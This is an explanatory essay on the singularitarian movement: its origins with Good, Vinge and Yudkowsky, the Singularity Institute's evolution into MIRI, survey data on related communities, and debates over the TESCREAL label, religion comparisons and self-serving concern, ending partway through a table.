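# Singularitarians: the community, its concern for the future, and the critiques of its funding and credibility

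## What a singularitarian is and where the name came from

A singularitarian is someone who believes that technology could produce intelligence greater than any human's, and who acts to make the outcome good. The singularity is the point at which this would happen and the future would become hard to predict. More loosely, "singularitarian" can mean anyone who takes the idea of a singularity seriously.

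The word "singularitarian" dates from 1991, but the movement took shape around 2000. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who was then twenty, published a set of principles for it and co-founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. Few people use the name now. The institute gave it up in 2013, and larger movements that never adopted the label have taken up much of what singularitarians worried about. Critics and defenders of singularitarians therefore often have different people in mind.

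### The idea behind the name

The core argument is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the first such machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also claimed that human survival depended on building it early. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) had written that the explosion might end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing was to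 give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Later singularitarian writing shares Good's urgency and fear.

Good's argument holds only if each round of improvement makes the next one easy enough. Gordon Worley described the optimistic case in *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, an undated guide from the early 2000s. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and then produces the next doubling in half the time. If the first design takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three, and the whole endless series takes two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Speed therefore becomes infinite at a definite date, which is roughly what mathematicians mean by a singularity. If every doubling took a year instead, growth would be exponential and speed would never become infinite.

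Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, attached the name to the idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction lists an article he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in 1983 as its earliest example. The version that most singularitarians read came ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

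- computers that "wake up" and surpass people
- large networks that do so together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman
- biological improvement of the human brain

Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called it that because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that a mind that ran those experiments even faster would pull ahead of humans in the same way that humans pulled ahead of other animals.

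Vinge acknowledged that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, hardware progress could level off before machines became intelligent enough to start a runaway. But if a singularity was possible, he thought nobody could prevent it, since every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage and a ban in one place would hand that advantage to someone else. People could still choose the starting conditions, and Singularitarians, who believed the singularity was coming anyway, took this as their task.

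The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word famous with a somewhat different idea, based on a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technology as a whole. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly forecast that AI will match everything a human can do by 2029 and that by 2045 people will merge with it and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. In *The Singularity Wars* (2013), a short history by an observer sympathetic to the institute, Joshua Fox counted three major meanings of "singularity" in use. A person can accept any one of them and doubt the other two. Yudkowsky favoured the intelligence explosion and Kurzweil favoured accelerating change. The third is presumably the "event horizon", Yudkowsky's name for Vinge's point that nobody can predict what happens after a greater mind arrives.

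### From believer to activist

The word "singularitarian" came from a small scene of futurists in the United States. It was coined by Mark Plus, one of the Extropians, a transhumanist group of the late 1980s and 1990s with a busy mailing list. Transhumanists believe people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. According to the transhumanist glossary *Lexicon of Terms*, Plus used the word in 1991 to mean "one who believes the concept of a Singularity".

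Plus did little with his coinage. Yudkowsky later recalled that when he decided to build a singularitarian movement, he asked Plus for ownership of the word and got it (quoted in an Alignment Forum entry on the term). He then changed its meaning. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) called singularitarians "the partisans of the Singularity", people who think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work towards it. "That's the key word - act," he wrote. He proposed a rough scale: helping when a chance turns up scores 25%, looking for chances scores 50%, and planning and creating them scores 80%. He admitted that for many people at the time, activism might consist of waiting for something to do. In his guide, Worley likewise wrote that a person could expect a singularity without being a singularitarian.

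Yudkowsky had first tried to turn every principle into a strict test, and found that most of them needed so many qualifications that they stopped being interesting. Four survived as parts of the definition:

- Singularity: a singularitarian has some picture of the event and takes it seriously, though the picture may be anything from very fast economic growth to a world that nobody can now imagine.
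- Activism: a singularitarian works to bring the event about, and merely expecting it is not enough.
- Ultratechnology: the event is natural and technological, with nothing mystical in how it happens. Someone may have religious reasons for wanting it, so long as these stay out of the engineering.
- Globalism: the event happens to humanity as a whole, and a singularitarian must be willing to share whatever fate most people meet.

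The last of these excludes some people who are trying to cause a singularity. Yudkowsky described someone who wants to be the first human to move their mind from brain to computer, believing that whoever does so first will "win all the marbles" and leave everybody else behind. That event would qualify as a singularity, but Yudkowsky would not call this person a singularitarian. He compared them to someone who wants liberty only for himself and might as well support a dictatorship. The rule is about the outcome a person works for, so selfish motives alone don't disqualify anyone. He considered it a necessary part of the definition because he feared that people with private ambitions would otherwise hijack the word.

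Yudkowsky's definition did not last long outside his own circle. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", applies the label to anyone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life", which is much easier than the work Yudkowsky's definition required. Some people also apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity, according to *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky founded. That use is close to what Plus originally meant. Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that those who kept to the activist sense should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians".

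### The neighbouring groups

Singularitarians have always shared members, readers and mailing lists with other movements. Worley called them an outgrowth of the transhumanist community that differed mainly in what it worked on. They pursued only the technologies that led to a singularity and left every other advance until afterwards. The Extropians, one of these movements, had their own philosophy. Max More (2001), the president of the Extropy Institute, defined an Extropian as a transhumanist who affirms the group's written principles, and he associated the group with values such as "Dynamic Optimism" and "Spontaneous Order". Yudkowsky was on the Extropians' mailing list but kept some distance from them. Replying in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, Twirlip of Greymist (1996) quoted a message in which Yudkowsky told fellow members to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, because "we are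 packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". Some Extropians did not accept the strong form of that idea. Members of the list argued about it for two weeks in September 1998, and Hal Finney (1998) asked whether posthumans would really be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond an insect's.

Three of the neighbouring groups came later. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, whose members study how to reason well and worry about AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Longtermists believe that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They pay particular attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. Each group includes people who are plainly not singularitarians.

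| Group | A member who is not a singularitarian |
|---|---|
| Transhumanists | A biologist who works to slow ageing and expects no machine to outthink people |
| Extropians | A list member who wants to live for centuries and foresees steady progress with no sudden break |
| Rationalists | A LessWrong reader who came for the essays on bias and does nothing about AI |
| Effective altruists | A donor who gives only to malaria prevention |
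| Longtermists | A researcher who works on pandemics and thinks superhuman AI improbable |

A person can also be a singularitarian without holding any longtermist view, for example by wanting a singularity soon for the sake of people now alive.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the label TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as a single bundle. (Cosmism, the least familiar of the seven, is close to extropianism.) Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, a magazine article sceptical of the label, defines singularitarianism in passing as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. That definition doesn't require acting on the belief, and by late 2026 it would cover a large part of the technology industry. Findings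 about effective altruists or AI researchers may be relevant to singularitarians, but only to the extent that the groups share members or motives.

Two more terms come up in the dispute between the movement and its critics. A stated concern is self-serving when it benefits the speaker and that benefit explains why the speaker expresses it. Benefit alone is not enough, because many people profit from things they sincerely believe. A costly signal is an act that is evidence of a motive because it requires a sacrifice that people without the motive would seldom make.

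### From mailing list to research institute

The organised movement began on email lists. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a Singularitarian mailing list run by Yudkowsky opened on 11 March 1999. On 1 January 2000 he posted a strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, to that list and to the Extropian and transhumanist lists. Another list, SL4, opened in February. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the highest level on a scale of how much strangeness about the future a person can take calmly.

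Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. The institute, now called MIRI, says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The *Principles* explain why Yudkowsky wanted to move quickly. He expected nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, to cause a short war across the whole planet, and he wanted a superintelligence to arrive first because, unlike a weapon, it could have a conscience. He also thought that delay would leave people then alive to die of old age. He had also assumed that a mind far more intelligent than a human one would be far more ethical.

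The first assumption Yudkowsky gave up was the last one, that a superintelligent machine would be benevolent because it was intelligent. MIRI dates the change to between 2000 and 2003, when he realised that it would be a problem to align such a machine with human values, that is, to get it to want what people would want it to want. In the 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he wrote of a time when he "was sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but no longer took it to guarantee kindness. The institute's tax filings from 2000 to 2006 describe its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, so a benevolent machine was the aim from early on. A later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, stated the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence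 explosion, and the aim no longer included speed.

Outsiders mostly met the movement through its conferences. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and then held one every year until 2012. Fox thought the Summits were always off-topic. Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and their presence made the institute look more serious even if they didn't share its views. Kurzweil helped launch the series and was on the institute's board for a time, at least on paper. A commenter on Fox's article who had looked at the minutes thought Kurzweil had not known he was a member for most of that period.

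Kurzweil worked mainly through Singularity University, which he and others founded in 2008 to teach people about fast-moving technologies. People constantly confused it with the Singularity Institute, also in the Bay Area, which was worried about the arrival of superhuman AI, while the university was largely enthusiastic about new gadgets. Fox reports that some of the university's graduates would say "I was at Singularity last week", and to him this meant the word had lost the meaning he knew.

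Meanwhile Yudkowsky had turned to teaching people how to think. He wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, first on Overcoming Bias, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson in 2006, and then on LessWrong, which he set up in February 2009. He did this partly to recruit people. According to another reply to Fox's article, writing about advanced technology had not attracted enough people able to think about the future "in non-crazy ways", so Yudkowsky gathered a community around good thinking and then returned to AI. Fox judged the tactic highly successful at finding researchers but a distraction from the institute's main purpose. In 2012 the institute spun off its rationality teaching as a separate body, the Center for Applied Rationality.

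The institute dropped the word "Singularity" from its own name soon afterwards. Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and the institute agreed to change its name as part of the deal. On 30 January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) gave brand confusion as the first reason, and added that researchers it had consulted said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan". Yudkowsky had called singularitarians "partisans" thirteen years earlier. When its new website opened that February, MIRI described a shift away from "movement-building". In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one commenter welcomed the change, saying the word "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

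The singularitarians' concerns lasted longer than the label, and other institutions took them up. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, founded in 2005, and a newer centre at Cambridge studied advanced AI as one existential risk among several. MIRI built closer ties with effective altruism under Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director from 2011 to 2015. Timelines Wiki lists EA Global, that movement's conference series, among those that continued the Summit's themes. Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker in effective altruism, became one of MIRI's funders and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. By then, many people worked on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, without ever calling themselves singularitarians.

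MIRI has moved furthest from where it began. It now holds that human extinction is the default outcome if the leading companies succeed in building smarter-than-human AI, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. The *Principles* of 2000 included Nonsuppression, which opposed bans on dangerous technologies because they would push the work towards rogue states and terrorists. Yudkowsky can still claim some continuity, since the same text allowed a singularitarian to support one kind of singularity and not others, and MIRI wants development halted only until alignment is solved. But he also wrote that humanity's best chance lay in creating the singularity "as fast as possible", which MIRI now opposes.

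### Who uses the word now

Critics who use the TESCREAL label probably use the word "singularitarian" more than anyone else. A few futurists still apply it to themselves or their outlook. The best known in Britain is David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists. His book *The Singularity Principles* (2022) sets out a "Singularitarian Stance", the view that superhuman AI is possible, could arrive within decades and needs careful management beforehand. This is closer to the activist sense of the word than to Kurzweil's.

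The word "singularity" has caught on much more widely than "singularitarian", and the heads of AI companies now use it for something they believe they are living through. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, titled a June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* and wrote in it that "the takeoff has started". Executives who talk this way seldom call themselves singularitarians. Several could fairly be called that under the 2000 definition, since they want greater-than-human intelligence, work full time to create it and say that everyone should share in the result.

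## Who belongs to the community and what holds it together

Few people call themselves singularitarians, and nobody seems to have surveyed them as a group. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of transhumanists, readers of rationalist blogs, and effective altruists. Most respondents are white, well-educated men with no religion. Their politics vary much more, and many don't expect a singularity.

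### Who answers the surveys

Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported on a 49-question poll funded by Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation. The poll ran for nine days in July 2012 and drew 818 responses.

Rationalists survey themselves often. LessWrong has surveyed its readers in most years since 2009, though only 279 took part in 2024. Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander that shares many readers with LessWrong, gets far more responses. Its *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers 5,975 people, and *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares them with the American public. According to the comparison, an AI wrote much of its code, so the finer contrasts deserve some caution.

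Effective altruists also have their own survey, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. Forlini (2026) repeated its main figures in the Fortune article *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. The 2024 survey left out religion, so the figure below comes from the 2019 round, which Rethink Charity published.

| Group | Year | Answers | Men | White | Age | Not religious |
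|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanists | 2012 | 818 | 90.1% | 85.4% | 55% under 30 | 81.4% |
| LessWrong readers | 2024 | 279 | 81.3% | 81.5% | mean 32 | 88.7% |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | 2025 | 5,975 | 87.8% | 86.8% | mean 37.6 | 77% |
| Effective altruists | 2024 | 2,078 | 68.8% | 75% | mean 32.4 | 86% (in 2019) |

All four groups are highly educated. Half of the Astral Codex Ten readers have a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14% of American adults. More than half of the LessWrong readers work or study in computing. About 30% of the effective altruists who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

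Pellissier noticed that transhumanists were alike in almost everything except politics: about 33% called themselves liberal, 27% libertarian, 17% socialist and 16% moderate. LessWrong readers split similarly, with 36% liberal and 28% libertarian. Effective altruists lean much further left, with 70% placing themselves on the left or centre-left, 7% libertarian and fewer than 5% on the right.

Critics often describe the whole community as libertarian, which best fits its early years. James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, made the same complaint from inside the movement. In IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he traced much of the movement's politics to "elitist, male, American libertarianism".

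The surveys also show that each group is far from uniformly singularitarian. Asked what the next 50 to 100 years would bring, 56.5% of the transhumanists Pellissier surveyed chose accelerating progress followed by a singularity, and 26% expected humans to progress slowly. Among Astral Codex Ten readers, 43% said they were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, while 35% had little or no worry. LessWrong readers gave a median date of 2040 for the singularity, but they were asked only when it would happen, so sceptics had no obvious way to answer "never".

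*Transhumanists as Nihilists* (Reynolds, 2008) reported that almost a third of respondents to a World Transhumanist Association member survey expected new technology to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic" change across the world by 2040. Reynolds, a critic, concluded that a large minority seemed happy to promote technologies they thought would do great harm. But the question measured what members predicted, not what they wanted, and a person who expects a cataclysm may be working to prevent it.

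### What self-selected samples cannot show

All these samples consist of people who chose to answer. Pellissier found most of his respondents through a few well-connected transhumanists, who shared the link with thousands of followers on social media. One editor he approached refused to publicise the poll because of worries about privacy and method. Nobody has a membership list to check the results against, and the team behind the effective altruism survey admits that no one knows the movement's true composition. The team suspects that less committed members are less likely to answer.

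Changes over time are even harder to interpret. The LessWrong survey drew 3,083 responses in 2016 and 279 in 2024, and the organiser attributed the latest drop largely to less publicity. Surveys of effective altruists have a similar problem. The share of respondents calling themselves "left" fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader suspected that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. Among the people the survey team could identify in both years, 27% of those who had called themselves "left" in 2022 had moved to the centre-left. Leftists were hardly more likely than centrists to have disappeared from the data. This is only weak evidence against an exodus, because the team could not trace roughly three-quarters of the 2022 respondents.

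The firmest finding is that men outnumber women. This gap appears in polls that different people ran for different groups over more than a decade, and it is too large for modest differences in response rates to explain. The exact percentages are much less certain. Surveys of this kind cannot establish, for example, what proportion of the world's transhumanists are white, or whether a movement attracts atheists or leads its members to become atheists.

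Another approach is to ask who finds these ideas attractive. In *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,840 people, none of them recruited as transhumanists. They were 4,770 anime fans, 1,507 furries (fans of animal characters with human traits), 236 *Star Wars* fans and 327 undergraduates at a university in east Texas. Each person rated, from 1 to 7, five statements about cloning to extend life, gene therapy against ageing, uploading one's mind before death, nanotechnology to enhance human abilities, and using technology to evolve humankind.

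*Star Wars* fans averaged 4.77, furries 4.50, anime fans 4.12 and the students 2.89. Men scored higher than the other respondents as a group, but gender explained only about 0.4% of the variation in scores, while the group a person came from explained 4%. The gap between men and others was about half a point among anime fans, students and *Star Wars* fans, and close to zero among furries. It was statistically significant only among anime fans, but the student and *Star Wars* samples were probably too small to confirm a gap of that size.

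Brooks and colleagues based "group identification" mostly on where they found each person. They did not ask the students which fandoms they belonged to, and they note that the students came from an especially conservative part of the country. None of the five statements mentioned superhuman AI. The study gives some reason to think that science fiction fans are more open to transhumanist technology than a group of Texas students. It cannot explain why nine in ten respondents to transhumanist polls are men, because a half-point difference in sympathy is far too small to produce that ratio by itself.

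### What holds members together

Most members have read many of the same works. Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, are the nearest thing LessWrong has to a canon, and 41% of respondents to the 2024 survey had read all or nearly all of them. More people had found the site through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's long fan fiction, than by any other route. Members also share a vocabulary from this reading. To "update" is to change a belief in response to evidence, and a person's "p(doom)" is the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe. These terms save time between people who know them, but also make it obvious who is new.

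Most readers connect with the community only through a website. About 65% of the LessWrong respondents had never been to a meetup, and 23% had attended a Secular Solstice, a winter gathering that rationalists hold in place of a religious festival. Around 13% had found a job or an employee through the community, and 9% had been in a relationship with someone they met there.

Some members live together in group houses, most famously around Berkeley, California, where the same people can be friends, colleagues and housemates. Even among people keen enough to fill in a survey, only 19% lived with housemates of any kind, so we may learn little about the average reader from even an accurate description of this inner circle.

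The groups also overlap less than outsiders tend to assume. Of the LessWrong respondents, 26% said they belonged to effective altruism, 31% said "sorta" and 43% said no. Their answers about the AI alignment community were similar. In 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 375 effective altruists and alignment researchers, giving each group a separate survey so that it could compare them.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the most direct study of how this scene produces its ideas. They examined four activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that building a community and producing knowledge had become parts of the same process.

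A student might read a forum, take its career advice, enter a contest for essays on AI risk, and win money and attention from people who already think the risk is large. The next reader could then find that essay on the forum. Forecasts circulate in the same way, giving members common numbers to argue over. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a paper critical of the field, draws on this work to describe AI safety as insular. It says that the field's researchers share methods, terms, goals and funding sources, and that the field grew up mainly outside universities.

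Much the same description fits any young academic field, since physicists and historians also have prizes, jargon and mentors who pass on their assumptions. The loop becomes a problem if nobody outside it checks the work. Silva's own figures complicate the charge of insularity. She and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences and found that the share devoted to safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Well over a thousand safety papers passed the conferences' ordinary review in 2025 alone, and many of the people who wrote them have probably never read the Sequences. Ahmed and colleagues may have described the centre of a field that is now much larger than the community that started it.

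### Studies of transhumanists

A handful of anthropologists have studied transhumanists. Farman (2022) reviews their work and his own in the encyclopedia entry *Transhumanism*, and argues that the movement first gathered around cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope of reviving them later. Ideas from science fiction had existed for decades, but cryonics gave people something to do. It brought together biologists, space enthusiasts, writers and computer scientists, many of whom later joined the Extropians. From his own research on cryonics, Farman concludes that its practitioners have invented a kind of "suspended" person whom secular law has no clear way to treat, because it draws a firm line between the living and the dead.

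The other studies he reviews found more variety than the American stereotype suggests. Anya Bernstein studied Russian transhumanists, who draw on a tradition of spiritual and scientific futurism older than the Soviet Union. She found them more collective and more concerned with kin than American libertarians, but just as preoccupied with the end of the world. They argued about whether a mind could exist without its body. Jenny Huberman compared transhumanist ideas of robot relatives and software persons with those of the Ojibwa people of North America, for whom many beings other than humans count as persons.

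Farman thinks transhumanists value only the sort of intelligence that computers can reproduce, and he calls the movement a project for claiming "particular techno-libertarian futures". He describes its membership as overwhelmingly white and mostly Anglo-American, which agrees with the surveys. His claim about libertarian futures fits the rich and powerful transhumanists of Silicon Valley better than it fits Bernstein's Russians or the socialists among Pellissier's respondents, and he acknowledges that the movement is not uniform.

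For *Imagining Techno-Transcendence*, a doctoral thesis in sociology, Hoyle (2024) planned to observe transhumanists at their conferences in the United States, partly undercover. She suspected that organisers copied the form of academic meetings, with keynotes, panels and university premises, to make their ideas look respectable. She could not test this because the COVID-19 pandemic forced organisers to cancel the events she had planned to attend. She instead studied public figures such as Kurzweil and Elon Musk, product demonstrations, and novels and television series about uploaded minds.

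She concludes that whiteness and masculinity are fundamental to how people imagine a transhuman future, even one that is supposed to have left race and gender behind. She points to the recurring hero who builds himself a new body and needs no mother. She also refuses to treat transhumanism as a social movement with a countable membership, because she sees it in images, machines and practices as much as in people. Her method suits a claim about imagery, but it can't establish what ordinary members believe. A woman who joins because she wants to live longer, for example, may have no interest in the self-made hero.

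### Whether they form one bundle

Gebru and Torres go further than the ethnographers and claim that the seven movements under their TESCREAL label belong together. In Silva's summary of their case, leading thinkers and organisations in AI safety are connected to several of the movements, and all seven share a picture of the future in which superintelligence brings either utopia or extinction. Gebru and Torres also argue that the movements descend, through their ideas about IQ and human improvement, from the eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human species by controlling who had children.

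The groups have people in common. Yudkowsky moved from the Extropian list to the Singularity Institute and then to LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which did much to make existential risk an academic subject. He brought some transhumanist ideas with him. Farman quotes Bostrom's 2002 analysis, in which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if its chance of becoming posthuman is "permanently thwarted", even if human life goes on. Most people who worry about extinction today would not consider that as great a disaster, but Bostrom's definition shows that the modern study of existential risk began with a transhumanist hope built into it. The groups have also had funders in common.

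The movement's descent from eugenics is a weaker argument, though it has a factual basis. Julian Huxley, a biologist who supported eugenics, used the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay of that name. But according to Farman, the idea re-entered circulation through Robert Ettinger, the founder of cryonics, whose 1972 book on the subject discussed Aldous Huxley for several pages but never mentioned his brother Julian. Later transhumanists adopted Julian Huxley and his circle as forerunners, so the movement partly constructed this lineage in retrospect.

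Even a direct line of descent from eugenics would be weak evidence against transhumanism. Modern statistics also owes a good deal to eugenicists, and nobody rejects a regression for that reason. The serious worry is about what transhumanists now propose. Critics whom Farman cites fear that a society that prizes enhancement will abandon people who are not enhanced, and that objection would be just as strong without the link to Huxley.

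Silva and Oduro offer their survey of conference papers as evidence that the inheritance still matters. Of the 2,182 safety papers they identified, 8 mentioned race in the abstract and none named Black communities. Their method partly explains this. They gave each paper a single main category, and their definition of AI ethics included discrimination, so a paper mainly about racial harm would almost always count as ethics. They also found that only 3 of 254 papers on race described racial harm in the language of safety, which suggests that the two fields do divide the subject this way. But counting abstracts can't trace a narrow idea of safety back to the eugenicists, because it could have other causes, such as a wish for problems that engineers can measure.

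Defenders reply that the TESCREAL label joins people who disagree about nearly everything important. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh compared the TESCREAL thesis to a conspiracy theory and said it left out the long history of left-wing hopes for technology. Ozy Brennan objected in Asterisk that the label lumps together groups with very different aims. Many examples support this reply. MIRI wants to halt the work that AI executives are doing. Hughes wants a democratic state to give everyone access to enhancement, while many Extropians did not want the state to interfere.

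The LessWrong figures suggest that knowing someone belongs to one of the groups helps a little in predicting what they think about the subject of another. Users of that site are far more likely than strangers to be effective altruists, but most don't answer with a plain yes when asked whether they are. "TESCREAL" works reasonably well as a name for a network with a common history, but it often misleads as a description of what any particular member wants.

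Critics on the right have lately lumped effective altruists together too. Forlini describes a string of attacks on effective altruism by Trump administration officials in September 2026, including a Department of War post that called for "Americanism, not effective altruism". These officials accuse the movement of spreading fear to hold AI back, whereas Gebru and Torres accuse much the same people of driving AI forward. Each side can point to real examples, because effective altruists include people who work at the leading AI companies and people who want to shut those companies down.

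### Whether they form a religion

The comparison with religion is older than the TESCREAL label. The science journalist John Horgan called the singularity a religious rather than a scientific vision. Dale Carrico, a rhetorician who has mocked transhumanists for years as a "Robot Cult", argues that superintelligence, endless life and limitless plenty are the old attributes of God restated in technical terms. Even Hughes, who defends transhumanism, has described singularitarians as millennialists, people who expect a sudden and total transformation of the world. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, finds that singularitarian ideas follow the same pattern as Jewish and Christian apocalypses, and Brooks and colleagues, following him, write of "the coming rapture of the Singularity".

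Singularitarians do resemble a religious group in some ways. They expect an event that will end ordinary history. It may save everyone, including from death, or destroy everyone, and what a small number of people do beforehand may decide which. They have founding texts and well-known teachers, and some of them gather at midwinter to sing. The loss of an earlier faith may play some part in the appeal. About 23% of Astral Codex Ten readers come from families with no religion or one outside the main categories, close to the 20% in the American public. Yet 77% of the readers are now non-religious, against 27% of the public. A critic could say that these readers have found a substitute for religion, but it's just as possible that people who give up religious beliefs for lack of evidence tend to enjoy a blog about evidence.

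Some transhumanists are openly religious. At the end of 2010 the Mormon Transhumanist Association (2011) had 120 members, 77% of whom believed in a god. All of them supported both the general declaration of transhumanist aims and a Mormon one. Jon Bialecki, an anthropologist who studied them, says that Mormonism and transhumanism "rhyme". Both include the hope of raising the dead and the idea that humans can become gods. But things that rhyme are still different, and these members evidently didn't feel that transhumanism had replaced their church.

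Whether singularitarians count as religious depends on what religion is:

- If it requires belief in gods or spirits, they fail the test. Yudkowsky's principles of 2000 insisted that nothing mystical could play a part in how the singularity happened.
- If it is a community that unites around things it holds sacred, as the sociologist Émile Durkheim proposed, the answer varies from person to person. Someone who lives in a group house, attends the Solstice and works full time to save the world may qualify. A reader who drops in for the essays does not.
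- If it is whatever a person cares about most, then singularitarians are religious, and so are devoted communists and some football fans.

Critics who call the singularity a religion usually rely on a broad definition of religion, then draw conclusions that require a narrow one, above all that the belief rests on faith. Here the differences from religion matter more, because singularitarians offer a mechanism, such as Good's intelligence explosion, and anyone can dispute its steps. Vinge and Kurzweil also attached dates to their forecasts, but religious groups have done that too. The followers of William Miller, an American preacher, expected Christ to return in October 1844, and some of them kept their faith after he did not. A date alone therefore proves little about the attitude of the person who sets it, though it lets outsiders find out if that person was wrong.

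Open dissent is better evidence against the comparison with religion. The Extropians argued openly over how strange posthumans would be, and MIRI now opposes the haste its founder once urged. Transhumanists also don't seem to revere a single prophet. When Pellissier asked them whom they most admired, Stephen Hawking came ahead of Kurzweil, by 46% to 39%. Theologians disagree and change their minds too, but few churches would survive reversing their main aim.

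"Cult" is a stronger accusation than "religion", since it implies a leader who controls followers and makes it hard for them to leave. The description doesn't fit a website whose surveyed readers have mostly never been to a meetup, but it fits some small groups on the edge of the rationalist scene much better. The most notorious are the Zizians, the circle around a blogger known as Ziz. Authorities have linked people in the circle to several killings. Brennan, who has written about such groups from within the community, puts much of the blame on isolation and on members' belief that a handful of people must save the world. Larger organisations in the movement share that belief in a milder form. This doesn't make them cults, but it gives members a reason to put up with treatment they would refuse from an ordinary employer.

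None of this settles whether a singularity will happen. Warnings of nuclear war also describe a sudden end to the world and a small chance of escape, but nuclear missiles are real. The religious comparison can still weaken one kind of evidence. If people would be drawn to a belief because it promises salvation, the fact that many clever people hold it is weaker evidence that it is true. Farman also objects that treating transhumanism as disguised Christianity misses what is new in it, including its technologies and its ideas about what a person is.

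## What would show concern for the future

Concern for the future means being willing to give up something now for people one will never meet. Singularitarians often talk as if they had this concern, but people with different motives can talk the same way.

Some people simply find the future interesting. They can follow every new AI model and argue about 2045 without wanting to sacrifice anything for the people who will be alive then. Others are afraid for themselves. Someone of thirty who thinks AI may kill everybody within ten years may want it stopped just to stay alive. Others are loyal to a group. They may give money, move to Berkeley and change jobs because their friends did, and would have done as much for another cause if their friends had preferred it.

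It is unusually hard to tell whether singularitarians are concerned for the future or for themselves, because many of them expect the decisive event soon. If AI could kill everyone by 2035, people who stopped it would protect themselves and their friends as well as everyone who might be born in the next thousand years. By contrast, a woman of seventy who pays for sea walls that her town will need in 2150 cannot be protecting herself. The best evidence of concern for the future would therefore be what singularitarians do about dangers they expect after their own deaths, or what they give when nobody will find out. Such cases are rare. Most of the available evidence is about whether singularitarians believe their own warnings, which they could do while caring only about their own survival.

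### Four meanings of "self-serving"

Critics who call the concern self-serving can mean four different things, and each would leave different traces.

| Reading | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker lies | An executive who thinks the danger is nonsense warns of it to impress investors | Private messages or investments that contradict the public warnings |
| The speaker deceives himself | A researcher joins a company and soon concludes that the world is safer if that company wins | Views that change with the job when the facts have not changed |
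| Incentives select who gets heard | Funders hire worried researchers, and equally good researchers who aren't worried find other work | Steady individual views, with success going to people on one side |
| The speaker is sincere and also profits | A student who fears AI becomes a well-paid expert on its dangers | Views that the speaker held before the benefit and keeps after losing it |

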